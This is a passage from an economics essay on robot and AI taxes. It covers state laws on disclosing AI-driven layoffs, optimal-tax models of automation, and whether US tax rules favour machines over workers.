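Supporters of a robot tax can fairly point out that tax law already contains many rough distinctions. Tax authorities decide whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, and whether a project is original enough for a research credit. When two subsidiaries of a multinational trade with each other, the authorities even estimate what unrelated companies would have charged, because the multinational could otherwise choose prices that shift its profit to a low-tax country.

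So a tax can depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, though it causes disputes and requires specialist staff. Such prices are also easier to estimate than the replacement of workers, because unrelated companies often sell similar goods at prices the authorities can look up. The nearest equivalent for a robot tax would be staffing at similar firms that had not automated. If the robot studies are right, those firms are a poor guide to staffing without robots, because competition from automated firms has already reduced their staff.

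American states charge employers more unemployment insurance tax when many of their former workers claim benefits. This is a more practical precedent, and it resembles the layoff tax that Brollo and colleagues considered. But it is not a robot tax, because a firm that lays off workers after losing customers pays as much as one that lays them off after automating.

An imperfect proxy can be good enough if it makes few enough errors. The share of machines taxed by mistake depends partly on how common replacement is. Suppose that 60 of every 100 machines replace workers, and that a test classifies 80% of each kind correctly. The tax then falls on 48 machines that replace workers and 8 that help them, so about one in seven taxed machines is taxed by mistake. If only 10 of the 100 replace workers, the tax falls on 8 that replace workers and 18 that help them, so more than two thirds are taxed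 by mistake.

The harm from each mistake depends on the tax rate. A charge of a few hundred a year on a helpful machine would rarely stop a firm from buying it, so a government that only wanted revenue might accept many errors. To stop a firm from replacing the worker who costs 60,000 a year with a machine that costs 45,000, the charge has to exceed 15,000. A charge that large, applied by mistake, can stop a firm from buying a tool that would have helped its staff. Firms would also relabel machines and rearrange staff to fall outside the definition, so a test that was 80% accurate before the tax would probably be less accurate afterwards.

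The difficulty of telling which machines replace workers is therefore a strong objection to a high charge meant to stop replacement. It is a weaker objection to a low charge on a clearly defined machine, as long as the government does not claim to know which workers the machine replaced.

### Making firms report layoffs caused by AI

A government that cannot tell why a firm cut staff could ask the firm. Several American states have started to do so by amending their versions of the WARN Act, a federal law that requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but none of these states taxes firms based on their answers.

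In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers on layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed. Employers who answer yes must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, according to the National Law Review, and none attributed a layoff to AI or automation. No company had yet done so when Giella (2026) reviewed the rules in December in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

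Companies have been more willing to cite AI outside the state notices. Giella reports that employers cited it for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all the cuts counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. These counts cover the whole country, while the notices cover a single state, so the two are not directly comparable. Firms' incentives also differ. Investors may welcome the news that AI is cutting costs, so some firms may exaggerate its role in public, while an admission to the state brings only bad publicity. If a robot tax of 10,000 applied to each replaced worker, a firm replacing 50 people would save 500,000 by leaving the box empty.

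New York's rules also exempt many layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York amends WARN Act to require disclosure of AI related layoffs*, explain that a layoff counts as a mass layoff if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff at a site. An employer with 1,000 full-time staff at one site could therefore usually dismiss 200 of them without filing a notice.

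Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are related to their use of AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Under that wording, a firm that lays people off because a competitor uses AI does not have to say so.

California's law, SB 951, goes further. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), it applies to workplaces with at least 75 staff, and covers mass layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days as well as closures and relocations. If AI or "other automated technology" caused the cuts "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must report how many jobs it is cutting for that reason, which tasks it will automate and what type of system it will use. The state must publish summaries of the notices. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026. It sets no starting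 date. Californian laws without one usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, but Giella gives July 2027.

Legislators repeatedly changed which job cuts the law covered. An early draft covered jobs eliminated "in whole or primarily" by automation and applied to cuts of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. By June the draft covered only layoffs of 50 or more that automation had caused "in whole", according to Thomson Reuters (2026). Almost any employer could have avoided that test by pointing to a second cause, such as weak sales. The final wording, "substantial part", is broader, but the law does not define it. The law defines AI but not "other automated technology", so an employer that dismissed clerks after buying accounting software would have to guess whether the rule applied.

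The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) would have required California employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a type of job because of AI. The final law left out this requirement and instead orders a study of AI's effects on hiring, due by 1 January 2028, which may recommend such a notice. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

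A separate New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on staff displaced by AI, working hours reduced or added, jobs created, and posts left empty because of AI. Both houses passed it in June 2026, as the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reported. In late August, supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The insurer with ten claims handlers would have to report its two empty posts only if it accepted that AI was the reason.

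Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced a similar federal bill in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report each quarter on layoffs, unfilled posts, hiring and retraining caused by AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators unveil bill requiring AI layoff reporting*. House members introduced a version in June 2026, but it had not become law by December.

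Reports like these could supply some of the data needed without being used for a tax. Barhoumi and colleagues call the lack of data on AI's use and its effects on workers a major constraint on policy, and want governments to track both in near real time. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner and other senators asked for questions about AI in the federal government's regular labour surveys, according to Warner's office (2026). Statistical agencies normally keep individual answers confidential, so employers have less reason to give misleading ones, but a tax authority could not use the answers to work out what a particular firm owed.

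## Whether taxing machines wastes output

Taxing machines would raise an economic objection even if a tax authority could tell exactly which ones replace workers. Brollo and colleagues based their objection on Diamond and Mirrlees's 1971 theorem, under which a government with enough other taxes should leave machines untaxed. No government has all the taxes the theorem requires, and economists have modeled robot taxes for governments that lack some of them. Several of these models support a tax, though usually a low or temporary one.

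### The production efficiency theorem

Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, considered a government that wants to raise money and redistribute income but cannot demand a different fixed sum from each person. It has to use taxes that distort what people buy and how much they work. Their theorem shows that, in most circumstances, a government that has set its other taxes at the best possible rates should keep production efficient, even if distorting it would help poorer people.

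The theorem has two main conditions:

- The government can tax or subsidise every final good and every kind of labour at a separate rate.
- Firms earn no pure profit, which is another name for economic rent, or the government takes all of it.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the government has chosen the best taxes, but the economy could produce more from the same labour and materials. The government could then slightly raise the take-home wage for a skill that some households sell and none buy, such as welding in a car factory. Welders would be better off and nobody would be worse off. Total demand would change only slightly, and the economy could meet it from its unused capacity. So the original taxes were not the best, and the best taxes must leave no such capacity unused. The argument works equally well with a small cash payment to everyone.

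A tax on machines leaves capacity unused because users must pay more for a machine than it cost to make. Suppose the worker who costs 60,000 a year works for a furniture company that sells 10,000 chairs a year. Her work adds 6 to the cost of each chair. A machine could do her job for 45,000 a year, or 4.50 a chair. A tax of 20,000 a year would raise the machine's cost to 65,000, so the company would keep the worker. Customers would pay 6 instead of 4.50 for this part of each chair, and the tax would raise no revenue.

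If the government instead puts a tax of 1.50 on each chair, the company installs the machine. Customers still pay 6, the government collects 15,000, and the worker is free to produce something else.

A lower charge of 10,000 would not stop the company from buying the machine, but it would add 1 to the cost of each chair. A tax of 1 per chair would raise the same amount. Diamond and Mirrlees explain their result by arguing that if firms have no profits to absorb a tax on a machine, the tax ends up in the prices of final goods. The government could instead tax those goods directly, without affecting how firms make them.

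The condition about labour matters because the charge, unlike the tax on chairs, supports the worker's wage. It makes the machine more expensive, which keeps up demand for her kind of work. A government that could set a separate tax rate for her occupation would not need the charge, because it could use the 15,000 from the tax on chairs to raise her take-home pay. Without a separate rate, the charge may be the only way to help her without also helping people in safer jobs.

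The condition about profit matters because a tax on machines can change how much firms' owners earn, so a government that cannot tax profits directly might reduce them by taxing machines. This could become important if a few AI companies earn most of the rents, but the main models of robot taxes are about limits on taxing wages.

### Workers whom the income tax cannot tell apart

An income tax depends on how much people earn, and usually not on their occupation. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, showed how this can justify a robot tax. In their model, routine workers do tasks that robots can also do, while non-routine workers become more productive when firms use more robots. "Robots" here means any equipment with these two effects, including software.

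The government wants to help routine workers, but it sees only people's incomes, not their occupations or hours. Suppose a routine worker earns 20 an hour and works 1,500 hours a year, for an income of 30,000. A non-routine worker who earns 30 an hour could make the same amount in 1,000 hours. If the government is too generous to people on 30,000, she may cut her hours to qualify. This limits how much the government can give.

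A robot tax narrows the wage gap. If it changes hourly wages to 21 for routine work and 28 for non-routine work, a routine worker earns 31,500 in 1,500 hours, and a non-routine worker now needs 1,125 hours to earn the same. This makes it less attractive for the non-routine worker to work less and settle for the routine worker's income, so the government can be more generous to people on low incomes. Bill Gates wanted a robot tax to replace lost revenue, but that reason doesn't apply in this model because automation raises total tax revenue.

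In the simplest version of the model, robots and routine workers are equally good at the same tasks, so firms use both only if they cost the same. The routine wage therefore equals the price of a robot including tax, and a 5% tax raises that wage by 5%. With the values Rebelo and colleagues chose to match the US economy, the same tax lowers the non-routine wage by about 5%.

The loss of output is small at first but grows quickly with the rate. Let τ be the tax rate and α the share of output that goes to non-routine workers. If nobody changes their hours, the tax multiplies the part of net output that depends on it by:

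(τ + α) / [α(1 + τ)^(1/α)]

Without a tax, this equals 1. With α at 0.48, the value for the United States, a 1% tax lowers it by 0.01%, a 5% tax by 0.26% and a 10% tax by 0.93%. The first percentage point of tax barely lowers it but narrows the wage gap, so a small tax is better than none. Each further point lowers it by more than the one before.

The argument for taxing robots depends on robots changing relative wages. If they raised or lowered everyone's pay by the same percentage, taxing them would waste output without making redistribution easier. The argument also fails if robots take over all routine work, because there would be no routine wages for the tax to raise.

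Rebelo and colleagues calculated tax rates with a fuller model, in which people choose an occupation when they start work and must keep it for four decades, while robots get steadily cheaper. In the 2020 revision, the best tax is 5.1% of a robot's price in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. After that it is zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before the tax began have retired. Younger people can still choose their occupation, and the government does better by giving them a reason to train for non-routine work.

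The economists measured the gain by comparing this plan with the best income tax they could design without a robot tax. The robot tax adds the equivalent of 0.21% of consumption, or 84 a year for someone who spends 40,000. Some groups are affected much more. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2%, or 880 on the same spending, and older non-routine workers lose roughly as much.

The best tax also depends on when the government starts. If it had started in 1988, the best rates would have been 9.1%, then 2.9%, then 0.7%, and zero from 2018, but a government starting in 2018 would choose 5.1%. The rates differ partly because a plan begun in 1988 would have led more people into non-routine work. But Rebelo and colleagues find that a government would also want to depart from its own plan. By 2018, some people who had entered routine jobs under the plan would no longer be able to change occupation,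 so the government would want to tax robots again to help them. A promise to end the tax is therefore hard to keep, and people who don't believe it have less reason to train for other work.

Not every model of this kind leads to a temporary tax. In earlier work by Slavík and Yazici, which Rebelo and colleagues discuss, the best tax on equipment rises over time and is highest in the long run. That model has a fixed number of skilled and unskilled workers and no technical progress. Rebelo and colleagues argue that if machines kept getting cheaper, the tax would fall to zero there too, because wages would drop so low that the affected workers would stop working rather than find better jobs.

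### Replacing workers in the middle of the pay scale

In a model with only two kinds of worker, a tax on robots always raises the lower wage. *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2018) uses three kinds: manual non-routine workers, who earn the least on average; routine workers, who earn more; and cognitive non-routine workers, who earn the most. A care assistant, a factory machinist and an engineer could be examples.

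A robot tax raises the machinist's relative wage, which narrows the gap with the engineer but widens the gap with the care assistant. This is the problem Brollo and colleagues raised. The government may want to tax robots if the first effect matters more, or subsidise them if the second does.

Thuemmel estimated the best robot tax for the United States, partly from Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on robots and local wages. If nobody can change occupation, the best tax is 1.8% and the gain is $21.14 per person per year. If people can switch, the tax falls to 0.86% and the gain to $9.22, because higher routine wages attract some non-routine workers into routine jobs and the added competition reverses part of the wage rise. In both cases, the best tax and its benefit become negligible as robots get cheaper. Thuemmel concluded that gains this small did not make a strong case for the tax.

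In the journal version, Thuemmel (2023) finds instead that the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheaper. But most of the benefit comes from improving the income tax, and the extra gain from taxing robots differently from other equipment is close to zero. The two versions differ on when to tax robots and whether to start with a tax or a subsidy, so it would be unwise to base a law on the exact rate in either. In both versions, a government with a well-designed income tax has little to gain from a robot tax.

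### A formula based on wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derived formulas for the best tax that require few assumptions about how the economy works. The main input is the effect of robots on wages at different levels of pay. According to Thuemmel, the others are the shares of income that go to labour and machines, and the tax rates people pay on additional earnings.

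Redistribution through the income tax discourages work. If robots lower wages near the bottom of the pay scale and raise them near the top, a tax on robots makes pay before tax more equal. The government can then reach the same distribution of income with lower income tax rates, so people keep more of what they earn and may work more. The robot tax should rise until the benefit of a further increase no longer exceeds the resulting loss of output.

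This method produced a range of 1% to 3.7% when applied to evidence on industrial robots in the United States. Brollo and colleagues cited that range, and MIT's *Should we tax robots?* also reports it. On a machine that costs 45,000 a year, the tax would be between 450 and 1,665. The furniture company saves 15,000 by replacing its worker, so it would pay the tax and replace her anyway. A tax at these rates would change the decision only for firms that save less than the tax by replacing a worker.

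Thuemmel points out that the formula is valid only if the government has already set its other taxes at their best levels, which real governments have not. The quantities in the formula can also change as automation spreads. Costinot and Werning found that the best tax may fall as automation deepens and inequality grows, even though rising inequality is the reason for having the tax. Something similar happens in Rebelo and colleagues' model, because cheaper robots make a tax reduce output more, and because routine workers work fewer hours, so raising their wage achieves less.

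Costinot and Werning's working paper also shows that technological progress is still desirable when the government cannot redistribute income as freely as it would like. In their framework, a government may have reason to tax the use of robots, but not to want worse technology.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

The models so far have no unemployment, and the government in them taxes robots only to redistribute income. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, gave a reason to slow automation even if the government does not care how income is distributed. In their model, displaced workers take a long time to move to other jobs and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime.

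Suppose a worker takes home 40,000 a year. A machine replaces her, and she earns 16,000 a year for two years before finding another job at her old wage. Over ten years she earns 352,000, an average of 35,200 a year. If she could borrow freely without interest, she could spend that average every year, 12% less than before. If she cannot borrow and has no savings, she must cut her spending by 60% for the first two years.

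The firm automates too quickly because it bears none of the displaced workers' loss. Beraja and Zorzi explain that this loss comes early in the transition, when the workers reach their borrowing limits. A government that slows automation moves some of the losses away from the years when people can least afford them.

Beraja and Zorzi find that the best pace of automation is considerably slower than the pace firms choose. The best policy produces a welfare gain of 4%, and slowing automation still brings important gains even when the government provides generous social insurance. Zorzi has said that the government could stop taxing automation after about 40 years, when displaced workers would have found other jobs or retired. By then, younger workers could have trained for occupations at less risk, so he sees no reason for a tax in the long run.

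A gain of 4% is about 19 times the gain in Rebelo and colleagues' model. But that model counts only what a robot tax adds to the best possible income tax. The government in Beraja and Zorzi's model has weaker tools for redistributing income, so a tax on automation can add more. Their result on social insurance shows that unemployment benefits would not remove the case for slowing automation, but it doesn't show how much of that case would remain if the government could replace most of a displaced worker's lost income.

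Diamond and Mirrlees briefly considered people who can save but not borrow, and expected production efficiency to remain desirable. The government in their model can set different taxes on goods and labour in each period, so it could support displaced workers when they most need the money. The government in Beraja and Zorzi's model cannot fully do this, so the case for slowing automation does not contradict Diamond and Mirrlees. It depends both on workers being unable to borrow and on the government being unable to get enough money to them in time.

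### Models that include AI

All these estimates draw on past automation, mostly from before generative AI existed. In April 2026, Nakatani and Miyamoto published *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, which uses a model that counts both robots and AI as automation capital. Nakatani works at the IMF, but the paper gives the authors' own views. It builds on *For the Benefit of All*, a 2021 IMF working paper by Andrew Berg and others, including Nakatani and Miyamoto.

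In the model, automation capital replaces unskilled workers and makes skilled workers more productive. Nakatani and Miyamoto raised the productivity of this capital by 50%, then varied one tax at a time and paid any extra revenue to unskilled workers. They compared only steady states, which an economy reaches after it has fully adjusted.

The best robot tax in this comparison is zero. A low tax makes unskilled workers better off because they receive part of the gains from automation. But it also discourages investment in machines, which reduces those gains and hurts capital owners. At high rates, even unskilled workers begin to lose.

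The result depends partly on how the economists add up gains and losses. They weight each group's percentage gain in consumption by the group's size, so a 1% gain counts the same for an unskilled worker as for a skilled worker with a higher income. By this measure, the best tax change they considered is cutting the consumption tax from 5.3% to 3.8%, which raises social welfare by 0.33% even though unskilled workers lose. A government that gave more weight to people on low incomes might choose differently.

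Nakatani and Miyamoto also find that the best tax on capital income is zero, which counts against the view of the IMF economists who prefer such taxes to a robot tax. But this finding depends on the model's assumptions. The model starts with a tax on capital income of only 2.2%, and they report that the best rate becomes positive if they assume the same tax rate on capital and labour income. When they assumed no improvement in automation, a high robot tax did less damage than a high tax on capital income, because it discouraged investment in only one kind of capital.

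Nakatani and Miyamoto's model covers only the long run, so it does not contradict the case for a temporary tax. Rebelo and colleagues also find that the best tax is eventually zero. Nakatani and Miyamoto's model leaves out the years displaced workers spend looking for jobs, which are the reason to slow automation in Beraja and Zorzi's model.

Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, study the question from the workers' point of view. In their model, a majority vote decides taxes, and voters can choose a partial basic income for workers. The best long-run policy is to tax capital more heavily than labour and use the money for the basic income. This is a general capital tax, not a robot tax, but it shows how much the results depend on whose welfare counts.

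Treating AI like a more productive robot may miss a difference in which workers it displaces. Nakatani and Miyamoto assume that automation displaces unskilled workers, but AI can also do the work of translators and programmers. If it mainly lowered the wages of well-paid workers, taxing it would raise their pay relative to everyone else's. Reducing inequality between workers would then be a reason to subsidize AI rather than tax it. The owners of AI companies might still gain at the expense of all workers, but a government could address that by taxing capital income or rents.

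AI could also weaken the reason for ending the tax. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the tax disappears partly because young people can train for jobs that robots make more productive. If AI took over those jobs too, new generations would face the same problem as the old one. Even then, a robot tax may not be the best response, because it helps workers by raising their wages, which does nothing for people without work. Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes for an economy in which labour earns much less.

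### Low and temporary taxes compared with a general one

The table shows how the main results differ. Rates are percentages of a robot's price.

| Model | Reason for departing from the theorem | Best policy | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Income tax cannot separate routine from other workers | 5.1% in the first decade | Falls to zero after three decades |
| Thuemmel, 2018 version | Income tax cannot separate three occupations | 0.86% if workers can switch, 1.8% if they cannot | Close to zero once robots are cheap enough |
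| Costinot and Werning | Income tax cannot separate many kinds of worker | 1% to 3.7% | May fall as automation deepens |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Workers cannot borrow enough, and the state cannot fully compensate them | Automation considerably slower than firms would choose | Tax ends after the transition |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Government wants to share gains with unskilled workers | No robot tax | Long run only |

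The rates are low where the government uses a robot tax only to assist the income tax, because the income tax can redistribute directly and the robot tax makes that a little easier. Beraja and Zorzi have a different purpose, which may require a large change in the pace of automation. How high the tax must be depends on how many firms are close to indifferent about automating. A charge of 1,500 would stop most firms for a while if they would save only 1,000 a year by automating, but it would stop hardly any if most would save 15,000.

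The taxes are temporary where they protect people already committed to an occupation. A machinist aged 55 may have no realistic way to become an engineer, but her grandchildren can consider the likely demand for machinists when they choose what to study. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, apply the same idea to trade as well as automation. They give formulas for temporary taxes that reduce the harm to workers from Chinese imports and from technology that replaces routine jobs. They also concluded that a more gradual reform would have been better in Colombia, which opened its economy to more imports in 1990.

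A general robot tax differs from these taxes in what it covers and how long it lasts. The economists define a robot by its effect on workers, so in their models the government already knows which machines to tax. A general robot tax would also fall on machines that help routine workers, and might lower the wages it was meant to protect. If a warehouse worker can move twice as many boxes with a powered trolley, a tax on the trolley makes him less productive.

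These models therefore support the IMF economists' advice against "blunt" robot taxes more than they support rejecting every robot tax. But they don't show that a practical version of the tax would be worth having. In Thuemmel's 2018 model, administrative costs of more than $9.22 per person a year would outweigh the gain. Beraja and Zorzi's larger gain could cover higher costs, but only if a real tax could slow the displacement of workers without discouraging too many other uses of machines.

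### Protecting workers now and delaying the gains

A slower transition gives displaced workers more time but delays the benefits of automation for everyone. To see when the delay is worthwhile, suppose machines could replace 100,000 workers who each produce 60,000 a year, and each machine costs 45,000 a year. Each replacement gains the economy 15,000 a year once the displaced worker has found an equally productive job.

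If firms replace everyone at once, so many people compete for jobs that each person takes two years to find one. If firms instead replace 20,000 people a year over five years, each person finds a job in one year. The table leaves out interest and counts only lost output.

| Cost to the economy | All at once | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost while workers look for jobs | 12 billion | 6 billion |
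| Gains delayed if each machine costs 45,000 a year | 0 | 3 billion |
| Total if each machine costs 45,000 a year | 12 billion | 9 billion |
| Gains delayed if each machine costs 15,000 a year | 0 | 9 billion |
| Total if each machine costs 15,000 a year | 12 billion | 15 billion |

With the more expensive machine, the slower transition saves 3 billion. With the cheaper one it costs 3 billion, because each year of delay loses 45,000 per machine. A country loses more by delaying a better technology. A government might still accept the 3 billion loss to spare 100,000 people a second year without work, but it should first ask whether it could support them for less.

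The assumption about job searches is just as important. If finding work took two years no matter how few people were looking, spreading out the layoffs would save nothing in this example. It would help only workers who retired before their jobs were cut and so never had to look for new ones.

If machines improve very fast, a tax may be useful for a shorter time. Rebelo and colleagues tested this by having robot prices fall as quickly as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015. The best tax was slightly higher in the first decade, at 5.7%, but only 0.2% in the second and zero in the third. In their model, people cannot change occupation but never have to search for a job. By contrast, Brollo and colleagues' simulation includes unemployment, and there faster disruption strengthened the case for a tax. The speed of AI progress is therefore not enough to settle the question unless we also know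 what happens to the people AI displaces.

Delaying automation hurts some workers. Engineers and managers earn less if their employers buy fewer machines, which is why older non-routine workers lose in Rebelo and colleagues' model. The automation tax in Brollo and colleagues' simulation also lowered average wages. Shoppers wait longer for lower prices.

Protecting routine workers can also affect what young people decide to study. Under the plan that Rebelo and colleagues consider best, 88% of people entering work in the first decade choose non-routine jobs, compared with 71% under existing policy. They also calculated the more generous support a government would give routine workers if it treated everyone's occupation as fixed. If young people could choose their occupations under that support, the share choosing non-routine jobs would fall by almost 40 percentage points. A government can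 reduce this problem by limiting help to people already in routine jobs, for example with a payment that depends on age or previous work. A robot tax can't be limited in this way because it raises routine wages for new entrants as well as existing workers.

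## Whether tax systems already favour machines over workers

Under the production efficiency theorem, a government should leave machines untaxed once it has set its other taxes at the best possible rates, but few governments have set them that way. If existing taxes already push firms to replace workers, a robot tax might correct a distortion instead of creating one. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where the effective tax rate is much higher on wages than on investment in equipment.

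### How a tax code can push firms to automate

Suppose a worker costs a firm 60,000 a year and takes home 40,000, with the rest going to the state in income tax and social contributions. The firm owes neither on a machine, so if one could do her job for 50,000, the firm would save 10,000 by replacing her. If the state collected neither on her wages and she still took home 40,000, she would cost 10,000 less than the machine.

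The tax on profits does not cause this gap. It treats wages and machines alike if firms can deduct the cost of both immediately, and it puts machines at a disadvantage if firms must spread the deduction for them over several years. Tax specialists call the amount of an investment that a firm can deduct a capital allowance, which Enache (2026) explains in *Capital Cost Recovery across the OECD, 2026 Update*.

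An immediate deduction lets a firm save tax sooner, but doesn't change the total it saves. With a 25% tax on profits, a machine that costs 100,000 eventually saves the firm 25,000 in tax, whether the deduction is immediate or spread over several years. Getting the whole saving at once, instead of in five yearly instalments starting now, is worth about 2,300 at a 5% interest rate, but only about 500 at 1%. A tax credit is more generous because it comes off the tax bill rather than off taxable profit. A 10% credit on the same machine would save 10,000 on top of the deduction.

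Deductible interest can turn a tax on machines into a subsidy. Suppose a firm taxed at 25% buys a machine for 100,000 and deducts the full price immediately. The deduction saves it 25,000 in tax, and it borrows the other 75,000 at 5%. The machine brings in 103,750 after a year, a return of 3.75%, and then wears out. The firm deducts the 3,750 of interest, pays 25,000 in tax on the remaining 100,000, and has 78,750 left, which repays the loan with interest. It breaks even although the machine's return is lower than the interest rate on the loan. If the lender pays tax on the interest, the state recovers some of this subsidy, but many lenders, such as pension funds, pay little or no tax.

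These rules affect AI less directly when firms rent it. A firm can deduct an AI subscription at once as an ordinary expense, whatever the rules on investment. The provider benefits from an immediate deduction for its chips and data centres, and may pass on some of the saving through lower prices.

### Effective tax rates in the United States

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) compares the return an investment earns for a firm with the return investors keep after all taxes. If a machine earns 5% and investors keep 4.5%, the effective tax rate is 10%.

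The economists calculated this rate separately for equipment, software and buildings. They also distinguished corporations from businesses whose owners pay the tax themselves, and investments financed with shares from those financed with loans. They then averaged the results, weighted by how much firms invested in each way. For the corporate tax, they used the share of profits companies actually paid, which was 17.5% in 2018, instead of the statutory rate of 21%.

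The estimated effective tax rate on labour was 25.5% of labour costs. This combined the 15.3% payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10% for everyone below the top 5% of earners. It also included part of the cost of benefits such as health insurance, because research suggests that workers value a dollar of benefits at only about 65 cents. The rate rose to 33.5% after including the public support that people lose when they take a job.

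The effective US tax rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000 and about 10% in the 2010s. It fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax act let firms deduct the full cost at once. More generous deductions explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

A difference in tax rates does not by itself prove that a tax system is biased. The best rates also depend on how strongly people respond to each tax. If a tax makes people save and invest much less, but hardly affects how much they work, a government should tax investment more lightly. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues used, the best rates on capital, τk, and labour, τl, satisfy:

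τk / (1 − τk) = m / εk

τl / (1 − τl) = m / εl − w

Here m reflects how much the government values extra revenue. The elasticities εk and εl measure how much the supply of capital and labour rises when the after-tax return or wage rises by 1%. The economists set εk at 0.65 and εl at 0.7, so people respond about equally to both taxes.

The last term, w, is a reason to tax labour less. Studies find that people who lose a job suffer lasting earnings losses of 5% to 25%, whereas in a perfectly flexible labour market they would quickly find a job just as good. The economists used 15%. Their results imply that m is about 0.236 and w about 0.115. The formulas then give a best tax rate of 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labour, while the actual rates in the 2010s were about 10% and 25.5%.

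### The estimated effects on jobs

Moving to the best rates would leave total revenue unchanged. In the model, it would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points, and firms would automate about 4% fewer tasks. Welfare would rise by much less, partly because people who work more give up time they value. The gain would be equivalent to 0.38% of consumption, or 152 a year for someone who spends 40,000.

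With these rates in place, the government would have no reason to tax automation separately. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore considered an automation tax only for a government that cannot fully reform its other taxes, perhaps because business owners resist higher taxes on capital.

If nothing else changed, the best automation tax would be 10.15%. It would raise employment by 1.14% and welfare by 0.09%, about a quarter of the gain from full reform. Output would fall by only 0.10%, because the tax stops the replacements that save firms least. At that rate, a firm would no longer replace the worker who costs 60,000 with a machine that cost 55,000, but it would still do so if the machine cost 50,000.

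Unlike a general robot tax, this tax applies only to tasks that people still do nearly as well as machines, the source of what Acemoglu and colleagues call "so-so" automation. They find that a government that cannot cut labour taxes should combine the automation tax with slightly lower taxes on other capital, because better equipment for tasks that machines already do can increase the demand for people elsewhere in production. A general robot tax would make that equipment more expensive too.

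They also considered how taxes affect the technology that companies develop. If past taxes have encouraged too much research into replacing workers, correcting today's tax rates may not be enough. The government might also need to subsidise technology that creates work for people and temporarily discourage research into automation. They did not estimate how large these measures should be.

### Objections to the estimates

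The result depends heavily on how strongly the supply of capital responds to taxes, known as its elasticity. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick called an elasticity of 0.65 unusual and cited research with estimates from 6 to 14. With an elasticity of 6, the formulas give a best tax on capital of roughly 5%, so even the 10% rate of the 2010s would have been too high. Acemoglu replied that individual firms may respond strongly even if total household saving does not. Those higher estimates also come from a temporary tax break, which can lead firms to bring forward planned investments. According to the paper, the US system remains biased against labour even with an elasticity of 1, but a much higher elasticity would reverse that conclusion.

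The model also assumes that labour markets work badly and capital markets work well. When Acemoglu and colleagues assumed equally large problems in both, the gains from reform fell by about half. The model has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show which skill groups gain or lose.

Zwick doubted that immediate deductions had done much to encourage automation, because interest rates were low and the deductions mainly changed the timing of taxes. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato found that employment rose by 2% more, and investment by 3.3% more, in US counties that gained a lot from the deductions than in counties that gained less. Wages did not change. However, another study cited by Zwick found that firms responding to the deductions employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. These results are consistent with the model, in which cheaper capital raises employment, but by less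 than an equally expensive cut in labour taxes.

Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the paper, pointed to French research in which automation raised employment in industries that compete internationally, but not in others. A tax that stopped a factory from automating might protect its workers' jobs only until foreign rivals took its customers.

Critics outside universities objected to the policy conclusion. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, disputed a related MIT report's comparison of taxes on labour and machinery, and argued that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports immediate deductions, wrote that the economists' example of supermarket self-checkouts omitted the productive work cashiers could do once machines took over the tills. This is a fair challenge, but the answer depends on how many cashiers find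 such work.

### US law since 2017

The 2017 act allowed the full immediate deduction only until 2022, after which it was to shrink in stages. Congress made the full deduction permanent in the 2025 tax act and added a temporary one for industrial buildings, as Enache describes in *Full Expensing in the United States and Canada Boost Worldwide Investment Climate*. The United States rose from 21st in 2024 to third in a ranking of how generously OECD countries let firms deduct investments, though it holds third place only for as long as the deduction for buildings lasts.

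Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the 5% rate when the full deduction was already in force, so the effective rate on equipment and software is probably near 5% again. Because the 2025 act did not cut the payroll tax, the gap between taxes on workers and machines is probably about as wide as in 2018, and permanent rules give firms more reason to plan around it.

In the deduction's favour, Enache reports a projection that making it permanent will raise US output by 0.6% and the capital stock by 1% in the long run. The extra capital includes machines that make workers more productive, so the deduction also helps firms that do not replace people.

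Similar changes are happening elsewhere. Lithuania introduced a permanent full deduction for machinery, equipment and some intangible assets in January 2026. The OECD describes supporting investment and relieving pressure on government budgets as the two broad aims of tax policy in 2025. Several countries meanwhile raised social contributions or applied them to more income, according to DevelopmentAid's *Governments advance tax reforms in 2025 as fiscal pressures mount*. A country that combines such deductions with higher contributions makes machines cheaper and workers more expensive to employ.

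### When replacing a worker is wasteful

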